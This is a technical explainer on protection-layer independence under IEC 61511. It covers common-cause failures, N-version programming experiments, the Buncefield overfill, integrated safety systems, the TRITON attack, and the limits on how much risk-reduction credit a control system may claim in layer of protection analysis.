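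The assessment can usually be qualitative. The rules are stricter if instruments alone must reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000 or more, as Kenexis explains in an article on the 2016 edition. The company must first reconsider a safer process design or protection without instruments, then look again at common causes among the instrumented layers. If it still needs the full factor from instruments, it must quantify the dependencies. Kenexis does this with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of component failures. A fault tree can include a shared transmitter as a single component, so the calculation doesn't treat it as two. One of the firm's examples is a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor, protected only by instruments, in which a runaway reaction could release hydrogen and flammable liquids.

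The overfill example needs a factor of only 1,000, so the company could settle for a qualitative review. The reviewers might note that the transmitters have separate housings and connections, and find nothing wrong. But with a beta factor of 5%, shared failures would use up the whole target. A qualitative review is good for finding paths between layers but poor for judging how much each one matters, so a rough calculation is worth doing even when the standard doesn't require it.

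### Why a hot backup controller is not independent

Clause 9.3.5 applies when an analyst claims credit for protection layers in the BPCS. Each layer must be independent and separate from the initiating event and from any other BPCS layer, to the extent the claimed risk reduction requires. A note suggests checking items such as processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, program databases and engineering tools.

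According to another note, an analyst should not count a controller and its hot backup (a second controller that stands ready to take over) as separate layers, because the two share parts such as the backplane (the circuit board that connects their modules), firmware, and the mechanism that transfers control from one to the other. An analyst might make this mistake because control system vendors often describe the arrangement as redundant.

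A primary controller and its hot backup are both vulnerable to undetected failures. The backup takes over only if diagnostics find a fault in the primary. If a programming error makes the primary hold the feed valve open, the diagnostics may find no hardware fault, and the backup wouldn't take over. Even if it did take over, it would run the same program and could hold the valve open too. Hot backup keeps the plant running through many hardware faults, but it doesn't provide a second protection layer.

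In safety controllers, by contrast, Marszal explains that the processors all do the same work continuously and compare results, so a fault in one processor shows up as a mismatch. A programming error still goes undetected if every processor runs the same program, because they all produce the same wrong result.

### Programs written by separate teams

One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams separately write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs in the wing flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling.

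*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to work separately on the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

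Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. The individual failure rates give the number of coincidences to expect if the programs fail independently:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the calculation, gives about 127 expected coincident failures in a million cases. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, nearly ten times as many. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected value, so random variation cannot plausibly explain the gap. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

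About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points form a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed none of the faults they described on the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately get the same parts wrong.

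They concluded that a system built with N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation assuming independence predicts. They didn't claim that the method was useless, and they had tested only one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They criticised the "casual programming process" and what they considered inadequate testing. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

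In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had counted identical faults, whereas independence concerns coincident failures. Two different faults can cause programs to fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the critics' study had tested for this. In their own programs, some coincident failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) went on to examine these faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

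They could also point to a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a development method close to the critics' own, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. That team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, which makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless students. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues later published the work in a journal as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

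Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for systems that must almost never fail.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It used the same specification with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case screening. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the correlation. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate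 the circle passing through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues counted how often a majority failed in every possible group of three programs. The average was 131 failures per million cases, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst groups failed 419 times because at least two of their three programs were wrong on the same inputs.

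The results of these experiments do not apply directly to a process plant. A level controller and a high-level trip do different jobs, so their programs have less in common than 27 solutions to one problem. But both may depend on the same assumptions about the liquid's density or the vessel's height. Using different suppliers and teams is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't justify assuming that the two programs never fail together.

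### The Buncefield overfill

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded. *Buncefield*, the official investigation report by the Competent Authority (the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, and the Environment Agency), describes an overfill much like the one in the worked example, except that supervisors controlled the filling themselves using a level gauge.

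Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, began receiving petrol from a pipeline at 18:50 on 10 December. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the level on the control-room screen stopped rising although the tank kept filling. The gauging system had three high-level alarms, but all of them used the reading from the stuck gauge, so none sounded. The supervisors habitually relied on these alarms to know when a tank was getting full.

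The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and sounded a separate alarm, but it didn't operate. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. It exploded just after 06:01, probably ignited by a spark when the firewater pump started. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

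The switch did not depend on the gauge. When the tank's floating lid rose high enough, it was meant to lift a weight, which would move a magnet and trigger the shutdown. Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever on the outside to simulate a full tank, then returned the lever to horizontal for normal service. The switch could also be used to detect low levels, in which case technicians would test it by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch such as the one on Tank 912, lowering the lever disabled the switch.

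A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's importance clear to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff apparently thought that it was only there to prevent tampering, and they did not fit it. After each periodic proof test, the lever either stayed in the disabled position or could fall into it, so a test could confirm that the switch worked and then leave it unable to work. In a retrospective on the accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, while operating staff said that it didn't.

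The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. That is about 50 times a year, whereas the level loop in the worked example fails once in ten years. Most of these failures did not threaten an overfill, but any analysis based on an ordinary failure rate would have been badly wrong. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called Motherwell, whose staff never identified the cause. The site's defect log did not include the repeated failures, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

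The gauge and the switch failed from different faults. A beta factor for identical components would not have predicted this, because the two devices had little hardware in common, but they did have the same management. The same contractor maintained the gauge and had supplied and installed the switch, and the site did not properly check the contractor's technical competence. Neither device had effective fault reporting. Tank 912 had stayed in use for about three months in 2004 with a switch that staff knew was broken, and another petrol tank had run for at least nine months without one. When the site fitted a new switch to Tank 912 in July 2004, it did not formally assess the change.

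The Competent Authority also describes how each weakness made the other more dangerous. The site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often disabled. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts and had a single screen that could fully show only one tank at a time. The screen had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the valves. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, adds that the gauging system could raise an alarm if a tank's level movements differed from those expected. Staff had not set this function up correctly for Tank 912.

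HSE's *Buncefield response* reports that five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. UKOPA (2008), the UK's association of pipeline operators, summarises the recommendations made after the accident. One was that depots like Buncefield fit a high-integrity automatic overfill system, physically and electrically separate from the tank gauging system. That separation protects against a stuck gauge, but a separate switch does not work if its lever is down. TAV's remedy was a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, so that a missing padlock can no longer disable the switch. UKOPA also reports that regulators found fundamental errors in a sample of the SIL assessments companies had carried out since the accident.

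## Control and safety on one network or in one controller

The gauge and the high-level switch at Buncefield shared little hardware, but many plants now connect control and safety to one network or run both in one controller. IEC 61511 allows this as long as the owner can show that the SIS stays independent.

### Four arrangements

The 61508 Association sorts plants into four arrangements according to how much the two systems share.

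An air-gapped SIS has no data connection to the BPCS. Each system has its own engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write programs and load them into the controllers. An interfaced SIS is the same except for a data link between the two logic solvers, typically a simple serial cable with a protocol that cannot carry messages on to other networks.

In an integrated arrangement, the control and safety logic solvers are separate but share a network. In some integrated systems, they also share an engineering workstation. In a common arrangement, one logic solver runs both the control programs and the safety functions.

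| Arrangement | Logic solver | Input and output modules | Network | Engineering workstation | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Often different |
| Interfaced | Separate | Separate | Separate, with a data link | Separate | Often different |
| Integrated | Separate | Separate | Shared | Separate or shared | Usually the same |
| Common | Shared | Separate, but sometimes in one rack | Shared | Usually shared | The same |

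The owner has more to prove as the control and safety systems become more closely connected. With an air gap, the logic solvers cannot affect each other through data, so the remaining questions are mostly about sensors, valves, power and people. For an interfaced system, the owner must also check every signal on the link, especially bypasses, and show that none can wrongly disable a safety instrumented function (SIF).

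The owner of an integrated system must show that nothing on the shared network can stop the high-level trip or change its settings. The proof must also cover the people involved, because one organisation often builds both systems. The Association advises separate documents and test procedures for the SIS, preferably separate design teams, and enough independence among the people who test it.

The hardest case is a common system, where the level control program and the high-level trip may run on the same processor. The owner must show that a fault in the control program cannot affect the trip. Otherwise, under clause 11.2.2, the control program has to meet the SIL of the trip. Maintenance is also harder, because a technician cannot switch off the control system's processor and leave the safety system running. The Association suggests at least considering separate racks for the input and output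 modules.

In 2017 the Association said that integrated systems were becoming more widespread but that there were still few common systems. Srinivasan and Karimi (2025), in *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, report that air-gapped and interfaced systems are in decline, partly because equipment from different suppliers is difficult to link. They give no figures, but both work for the industrial insurer FM, which has reason to follow such trends.

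### Separation inside shared equipment

Suppliers can keep control and safety separate in several ways when the two share equipment. One is to give the safety program its own processor, or two processors of different types that check each other. If both programs share a processor, the controller has to reserve memory and running time for the safety program. It can also monitor whether the safety program's steps run in the right order and on time. Siemens, a supplier that favours integration, also describes data signatures that reveal corrupted messages or unauthorised program changes in its 2017 white paper *Managing Your Risk*.

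A product's design history also matters. ABB Review's *Integrated but separate*, also from a supplier, claims that the company's High Integrity controller was designed for its purpose from the outset, rather than being a control system with safety functions added later.

Suppliers handle communication with the "black channel" principle, which treats the network as untrusted. The sender adds a sequence number, an address and a checksum to each safety message. The receiver checks all three and also runs a timer. If a message is late, missing, altered or meant for another device, the receiver puts its function in the safe state. The switches and cables between them therefore need no safety certification, although an unreliable network will cause unnecessary shutdowns. These checks are for accidental errors, so deliberate tampering requires separate protection.

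Access protection controls the changes people can make to the safety program. A workstation shared between control and safety normally requires separate authorisation for these changes, and a plant can still buy a second workstation if it wants one.

Finally, The 61508 Association expects products in all four arrangements to be certified against IEC 61508 by an outside body. This certification is good evidence about the inside of a controller, which few plant owners could examine themselves. But the certifier has not seen the plant's firewall rules or its list of people with passwords, so the owner has to check those.

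### Is a shared system safer or more dangerous?

Sharing saves on spare parts, training and cabling, and it removes a source of data errors. In an interfaced system, engineers have to build the link from scratch and match each signal by hand, so a level in metres can arrive as a percentage. Siemens adds that the general-purpose protocols on such links are poorly suited to bypass commands, while integrated systems have certified safety communication for them. The Association also says common systems have better diagnostics.

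Suppliers argue that integration also helps security. According to Emerson's *Cybersecurity Considerations in Safety Instrumented System Architectures*, the owner of a separate SIS has to maintain two sets of defences, and staff often update the SIS with USB drives, which are hard to protect. Siemens points out that malware has reached even the International Space Station several times. An air gap can also make people careless.

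One set of independent tests partly supports the suppliers. Tinnel and Lindqvist (2021), in *Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report*, describe four assessments of commercial safety equipment for a consortium of oil and gas companies and the US Department of Homeland Security. Modern transmitters and valve controllers accept setting changes from a central computer. In integrated systems these commands pass through the SIS, which can block them, while in the interfaced systems examined they went through a device that only passes them on. The integrated route carried less risk of unauthorised changes when the SIS's protective features were switched on, but the two routes were equally risky when they were off.

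The same tests showed that a physical write-protect switch on the instrument was the only complete protection against such changes. Only 33% of the sampled devices had one.

The first argument against sharing is that a shared system is hard to prove safe. A textbook chapter from GlobalSpec notes that some safety standards ban using the BPCS for safety functions and others strongly discourage it. Sharing equipment also tends to mean that one team manages both systems with the same tools, so one misunderstanding can affect both the level controller and the trip, even if the hardware is certified.

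The suppliers' security argument is sound regarding the chance of a break-in, since two badly maintained systems can be worse than one good one. But integration also changes what an intruder can reach after a break-in, and that may matter more for a rare and severe accident.

### Security as a path across the boundary

*Cyber LOPA* (2020), a proposal for adding security to layer of protection analysis, points out that the method can no longer treat the BPCS and the SIS as independent once cyberattack counts as a possible failure, because an intruder can deliberately make both fail together.

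In the overfill example, suppose an attacker gains control of a shared engineering workstation once in 1,000 years, overfills the vessel through the level loop, and disables both the second control layer and the SIF. That alone adds 0.001 overfills a year, ten times the company's target, however reliable the hardware is. To keep this path to a tenth of the target, the company would have to show that it leads to an overfill no more than once in 100,000 years. Nobody has the data to support that claim, and past rates are a poor guide because attackers change their methods. Any software with access to the workstation, including AI tools, could cause an overfill in the same way.

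Clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security assessment, which the 2003 edition did not. The owner must describe the devices the assessment covers, the threats to them, and the likely consequences. Threats include human error as well as deliberate attack. The assessment must consider every phase from design to maintenance, determine whether the plant needs more risk reduction, and record the measures taken.

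Clause 11.2.12 requires the SIS design to provide "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks". This covers only risks identified in the assessment, so the clause does not require designers to close a path that is missing from it.

Neither clause gives a method, but notes to the standard refer to other documents for one, mainly IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems. The series divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. The SIS in an integrated system can have its own zone behind a firewall, whereas a common system puts control and safety in one zone. A shared workstation complicates this division because it belongs to both zones.

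IEC 62443 also has security levels from 1 to 4, which are easy to confuse with SILs but unrelated to them. A security level is a qualitative judgement about how strong the defences must be, so a SIL 3 function does not automatically need security level 3. *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC, 2019), a technical report, gives guidance on using IEC 62443 together with IEC 61508. According to Siemens, security provides an environment in which safety functions can work, and safety calculations assume that security succeeds. The SIF's PFD of 0.01 therefore holds only if nobody has tampered with the SIF.

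On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal recommends assessing the BPCS and the SIS together. He argues that an attack on the SIS alone usually achieves nothing, because the attacker also has to create the dangerous condition. This is true on the day of the attack, but a disabled SIF is a hidden fault, and a later ordinary failure of the level loop may create the dangerous condition without any further action by the attacker. With the SIF disabled, the overfill vessel would have 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 overfills a year, a hundred times the target.

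His assessment method, which he and Jim McGlone describe in their book *Security PHA Review*, reuses the plant's existing hazard analysis. For each accident scenario, the team checks whether an attacker could remotely cause the initiating event and defeat every layer of protection. If at least one layer, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, can't be defeated remotely, the scenario needs no further work. If they all can, the team adds one that can't be defeated remotely or requires a higher security level.

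The overfill vessel fails this test because the level loop, the second control layer and the SIF are all programmable. A float switch wired directly to the feed pump's power supply would solve the problem without a network connection. Relying on the switch is easier to defend than relying on any estimate of how often attackers succeed. The method is less effective for causes that the original hazard analysis missed, and it leaves the choice of firewalls and passwords to security specialists.

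### The TRITON attack

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware that became known as TRITON or TRISIS. In a white paper that same year, Siemens wrote that there were "very few, if any" recent cases of a security breach compromising a SIF.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) outlines how the intruders entered the company's office network, moved to the plant's control network, and then reached the SIS, which used Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. The malware gave them complete remote control of the SIS, so they could have stopped it from acting in an emergency or made it act unsafely.

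The attackers never got that far, because several controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware and put the plant in a safe state, first in June 2017 and again in August. E&E News, which identified the plant as Petro Rabigh on the Red Sea coast, reports that control-room staff saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant when the August shutdown began.

The plant missed its first chance to find the intruders after a June shutdown that involved one controller. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) covers a conference account by Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown. In June, engineers looked for mechanical and engineering causes, ruled the shutdown a malfunction and restarted. In August, the intruders affected six controllers. Each outage lasted about a week. The June mistake is understandable, because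 staff get used to unnecessary shutdowns from fail-safe equipment.

A US indictment accuses an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute of taking part. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the conspirators later researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them.

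In Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, Schneider Electric's managers stressed that the controller had worked as intended. It had, and its fail-safe design was partly responsible for the shutdown. But the shutdown also depended on the attackers' mistakes. Malware without those bugs might have remained in the controllers until the next real demand on the safety system.

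The attack is weaker evidence against buying control and safety systems from one supplier than it may appear. Control Engineering reports that the intruders had also breached the plant's distributed control system, which came from a different supplier from the safety system. Gutmanis found that the plant's design was secure on paper, but that staff had badly configured the boundary between the office and control networks. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues add in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that the owner had not properly separated the safety network from the other networks.

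Keeping the controllers' key switch out of the "program" position would also have helped. Triconex controllers accept new software only when the key is in that position. According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, the malware needed both access to the safety network and the key set to "program". Someone had left the key there while the plant was running, and the controller cabinets were unlocked.

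The FBI's advice after the attack is stricter than anything in IEC 61511. The FBI says safety systems should always be on isolated networks, with their engineering workstations connected to nothing else. Where other systems need data from the SIS, a one-way gateway should let the data out and nothing in. Operators should get an alarm whenever a key is in the program position.

This conflicts with Siemens' view that relying on air gaps is misguided, but less than it seems, because a one-way gateway still lets the BPCS compare its level reading with the SIS's, which is the most useful part of integration. Operators can no longer send bypasses and resets from their ordinary screens, but a dedicated SIS screen in the supervisor's office can handle those. For a SIF that prevents deaths, the inconvenience seems justified. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend layers that can't be reached over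 any network, such as relief valves, dikes and relay-based safety logic.

### How many plants do the assessment?

Ten years after clause 8.2.4 appeared, there are many accounts of plants neglecting it but little data. In *Silent failure* (Processing Magazine, 2026), Denrich Sananda of the security consultancy Arista Cyber writes that companies commonly treat the assessment it requires as the IT department's job. Sananda keeps finding networks with hardly any separation between control and safety, workstations with outdated software, and backups that nobody has tested. The article doesn't say how many plants have these problems, and Sananda, as a consultant who sells such assessments, sees the plants that need help and has reason to stress their problems.

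Marco Ayala of ABS Consulting describes similar conditions in Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring faster than it can* (2026). On site visits, he finds that staff have stopped noticing unlocked panels, workarounds on security controls, and "temporary" network connections. An assessment based on drawings would miss all of these. Chemical Processing also criticizes sites that call their SIS air-gapped. According to the magazine, few systems are, but the label encourages owners to meet the formal requirements and look no further, and IEC 61511's lack of detail makes this easy.

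The best recent numbers cover industrial security in general. In a 2025 survey by the training organisation SANS, 21.5% of organisations had had a security incident in the past year, and four in ten of those incidents disrupted operations. Regulated sites had incidents about as often as others but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts, according to SANS (2025). Regulation may explain the difference, but regulated sites may also be larger and better staffed. The survey does not separate safety systems from other equipment, so it cannot show how many plants have met clause 8.2.4.

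## How the factor-of-ten limit works in a risk calculation

A company that has separated its control and safety systems must still decide how much credit each one gets in a layer of protection analysis. The SIL of each SIS function determines that function's credit. For the BPCS, a few short clauses in IEC 61511 govern the credit, and they apply to any control system that the company has not built and run to the standard.

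### The clauses

Clause 9.3.1 lets an analyst count the BPCS as a protection layer, and clause 9.3.2 limits each such layer to a risk reduction factor of 10. The analyst therefore has to assume the layer fails on at least one demand in ten, however good the software is. Under clause 9.3.3, a company that wants to claim a factor above 10 must have a BPCS "designed and managed to the requirements within the IEC 61511 series".

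Clause 9.3.4 limits how many protection layers the BPCS may supply against an event. The limit is one layer if a BPCS failure started the event and two if something else did. Each layer must also meet the independence requirement of clause 9.3.5.

When a BPCS failure is the initiating event, clause 8.2.2 does not allow the analyst to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 0.0876 failures a year, or about one every 11 years, and most companies round it to 0.1 a year. The overfill example uses the rounded figure for the level loop.

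On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal describes clause 8.2.2 as probably the most criticised in the standard. If each control loop had 0.1 dangerous failures a year, a very small plant with 100 loops would have ten a year, and few engineers think that matches their own plant. He agrees that the failure rate is pessimistic for hardware. But operators can switch a loop to manual without a formal change procedure, and a loop left in manual does not respond to a disturbance. A company that wants to use a lower rate for a particular loop has to prove it, and may have to design and operate the loop as a SIL 1 function.

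Without clause 8.2.2, the limit in clause 9.3.2 would be easy to avoid. An analyst who wanted a credit of 100 for control software could assume that the level loop fails once in 1,000 years rather than once in ten, and would calculate the same number of overfills.

### From "below 10" to "at most 10"

The 2003 edition, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, limited the factor to "below 10" and required conformity with the standard for claims "greater than 10". Neither rule covered a claim of exactly 10. Nearly everyone claimed that figure, since most LOPA procedures had used 10 for a control layer since the early 1990s, according to Kenexis. The 2016 wording removed the gap without changing the arithmetic in practice.

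The counting rule was a bigger change. The 2003 text limited the credit for "a BPCS" used as a protection layer but did not specify how many layers one BPCS could provide. Readers could conclude that the whole control system got a credit of less than 10, however many protective functions ran in it, or they could multiply three functions together and claim nearly 1,000. The 2016 rule is looser than the first reading and much stricter than the second.

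Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports a summary by the consultant Angela Summers, in which the BPCS may provide two protection layers with a combined risk reduction factor of 100. This is correct when the event starts outside the BPCS. If the BPCS itself starts the event, as in the overfill example, its maximum credit is a factor of 10.

### The overfill vessel in four cases

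The second control layer, which stops the feed pump, and the SIF, which closes a shutdown valve, must together reduce the vessel's overfill risk by a factor of 1,000. The more credit the control layer gets, the less risk reduction the SIF has to provide.

In the first case, the analyst gives the control layer no credit. The SIF must supply the whole risk reduction factor of 1,000, so it needs a PFD of 0.001, at the strict end of SIL 2. This is hard to achieve with one valve. If the valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 per year, technicians would have to test it every five weeks to reach 0.001, with no allowance left for failures of the transmitter or logic solver. The company would probably install a second shutdown valve.

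In the second case, the calculation credits the control layer with a factor of 10, so the SIF must reduce risk by a factor of 100, at the strict end of SIL 1. The same valve, tested twice a year, uses half of the allowed PFD, leaving the other half for the transmitter and logic solver.

The limit prevents a company from claiming a risk reduction factor of 100 or 1,000 for ordinary control software. If the company could claim 100, the remaining factor would be 10. SIL 1 begins above 10, so the vessel would need no SIL-rated function, and an alarm with operator response could provide that factor. If the company could claim 1,000, it could meet the target in the calculation with no other layer and leave out the SIS.

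The last two columns of the table give the result if the analyst's claim is wrong and the control layer really achieves a factor of 10.

| Credit for the control layer | Factor left for other layers | What the vessel needs | Overfills per year if the control layer really achieves 10 | Multiple of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | SIL 2 function | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | SIL 1 function | 0.0001 | 1 |
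| 100 | 10 | No SIL-rated function | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | No SIS | 0.01 | 100 |

Claiming too much credit for the control software is dangerous because it can lead a company to leave out other protective equipment. The software is equally good in the second and last rows, but the vessel overfills a hundred times as often in the last row because the company has not installed the SIF. The company would be slow to discover the mistake from experience, because even at 0.01 overfills a year, the plant would probably run for decades without one.

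The limit does not guarantee that every hazard has a SIL-rated function. For a less serious accident that the company tolerates once in 1,000 years, the layers would need to reduce the frequency by a factor of only 100. A control layer with a credit of 10 and one other ordinary layer outside the BPCS would be enough.

### Certified and conforming

A certificate for the controller alone does not lift the limit, because clause 9.3.3 depends on how a company designs and manages the BPCS. Suppose a company wants the third case, so it buys a controller certified as suitable for SIL 2 functions and runs the pump-stopping program in it. The company cannot claim a factor of 100 based on the certificate alone.

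The certificate, normally to IEC 61508, is evidence of how the manufacturer developed the controller and how often its hardware is likely to fail. It does not cover the level sensor, the switch that stops the pump's motor, the program that the plant's engineers write, or what people do with the system over the next twenty years. The 2003 edition required only that the BPCS be "designed" to the standard. The second edition added a requirement on management, which Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) includes among the changes that process safety specialists should know about.

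According to the official guidance to the 2016 edition, reproduced in the Scribd collection, a company that designs and manages a BPCS as a SIS needs a hazard and risk analysis, design documentation, a functional safety management system, validation of changes, and formal control over who may make them. However good the controller is, the function does not conform if a control engineer can raise the pump's stop level without approval.

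Clause 9.3.3 also applies to the whole BPCS, not just the function that earns the credit. If hundreds of ordinary control loops share the certified controller, the company has to show that each loop can't interfere with the pump-stopping function, or bring that loop up to the standard. The same requirement applies to non-safety equipment inside a SIS. By the end, the company has in effect built a SIS within its control system. Clause 9.3.3 therefore allows a higher credit only for control equipment that has been turned into safety equipment.

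A certificate is not strictly necessary either. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, equipment can meet either IEC 61508 or the selection rules in clause 11.5 of IEC 61511, which allow a company to rely on its own operating experience with a device. Certification can save much of the work of justifying a device that way.

### When a control layer earns less than ten

The factor of 10 is a maximum, and under the guidance in the Scribd collection, the company should justify even that much credit. The evidence can be a reliability analysis or data from earlier use, together with the procedures for operating, maintaining and changing the function. The company should also write a specification for the function, restrict access to its program, and check that the function still works after changes to the BPCS. Putting the function in manual counts as a bypass, which requires approval and substitute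 protection beforehand.

Test frequency alone can determine whether a layer qualifies for its credit. Suppose the second control layer develops hidden dangerous faults 0.1 times a year, the same rate as the level loop. If technicians test it every two years, its average PFD is just under 0.1, which supports the claimed risk reduction factor of 10. If nobody tests it for five years, its average PFD is about 0.21, and the layer reduces the frequency of overfills by a factor of less than five.

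Companies have often neglected this work. Marszal calls the documentation of protective functions outside the SIS "hit or miss". When he recorded his Kenexis episode in January 2025, the US committee was discussing a standard, ISA 84.91.03, that would require companies to document and test every instrumented layer they take credit for. The requirements for control layers would be lighter than those for SIFs, and companies would not necessarily have to calculate the PFD.

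A control layer gets no credit if it depends on the part whose failure started the event. Marszal's main example is "minimum fire" on a fired heater, in which the BPCS responds to low liquid flow through the tubes by turning the fuel down to a small flame until the flow returns. Low flow can make the tubes overheat and burst, so a SIF shuts off the fuel. Restarting the heater means purging the firebox of gas and relighting the burners, which may disrupt the rest of the plant. The tubes usually take many minutes to fail, and sometimes much longer, so some companies delay the SIF to let the BPCS act first.

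If the flow stopped because a pump failed, minimum fire can get credit for a factor of 10. If the flow control loop caused the loss, minimum fire probably gets no credit, because it normally uses the same flow sensor as the loop. An analyst therefore can't use the same credit for every cause, even though the function is identical.

A shared valve has a similar effect. Suppose the overfill vessel's second control layer had its own sensor but closed the ordinary feed valve instead of stopping the pump. Suppose also that a jammed feed valve accounts for 0.04 of the level loop's 0.1 dangerous failures a year. The control layer can do nothing about those failures, and it misses one in ten of the rest:

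average PFD = (0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.1) / 0.1 = 0.46

The layer roughly halves the frequency of overfills, so a credit of 10 would be far too high. LOPA practice is usually to give such a layer no credit, which returns the vessel to the first case. If the company has already installed a SIL 1 function because it was relying on the control layer, it now needs a SIL 2 function.

A layer can also act too slowly to prevent the hazardous event. The 2016 edition defines the process safety time as the time between a failure in the process or the BPCS and the hazardous event if no SIF acts. If the vessel overflows ten minutes after the level transmitter sticks, a control layer that needs fifteen minutes to stop the flow should get no credit.

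### Several functions in one controller

The counting rule can be hard to apply because a plant's control functions often run on the same processor, and the analyst has to decide whether they are independent enough to count separately.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety's LOPA book has two methods for counting multiple functions in one basic process control system (BPCS) as independent protection layers (IPLs). The Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* summarises both. Approach A assumes that when one control loop fails, every other function in the same logic solver fails too. Under this approach, the overfill vessel's pump-stopping function would get credit only if it ran in a different controller from the level loop.

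Approach B assumes that the fault probably lies in a sensor or a final element, since these are more likely to fail than the logic solver. The other functions can then keep their credit, but each needs its own sensor and final element. They should not share input or output cards unless the company has good data on the cards' reliability, because cards can fail more often than the processor. The company also has to restrict access to the programs and collect performance data over long periods.

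Like clause 9.3.4, Approach B allows at most two layers if the cause is outside the BPCS, and one if the BPCS started the event. Under this approach, two operator responses should not count as two layers unless the analyst can fully demonstrate their independence, since an operator who is busy elsewhere may miss both alarms.

Alarms also count toward the limit if the BPCS displays them. On the fired heater, a high tube temperature sets off an alarm on the control-room screen, and the operator can then cut the fuel. If a pump failure stopped the flow, the analyst may count both the alarm and minimum fire. If the flow loop caused the problem, its failure is already one of the two uses of the BPCS allowed in an accident sequence, so the analyst may count either the alarm or minimum fire, but not both. Normally only the alarm qualifies, because minimum fire shares a flow sensor with the failed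 loop.

Kenexis supports the limit of two with fault trees. If two control layers share only the processor, Marszal finds that they can reach a combined factor of 100, but further layers on the same processor can't bring the total to 1,000. Some illustrative numbers explain this. Say that the separate parts of each layer fail on 9% of demands and the shared processor fails on 0.1%:

one layer: 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.09 ≈ 0.091, a factor of 11

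two layers: 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.09² ≈ 0.0091, a factor of 110

three layers: 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.09³ ≈ 0.0017, a factor of about 580

The second layer reduces the risk by a factor of 10, but the third reduces it by a factor of only about 5. However many layers the company adds, the total reduction stays below a factor of 1,000 because the processor fails once in 1,000 demands.

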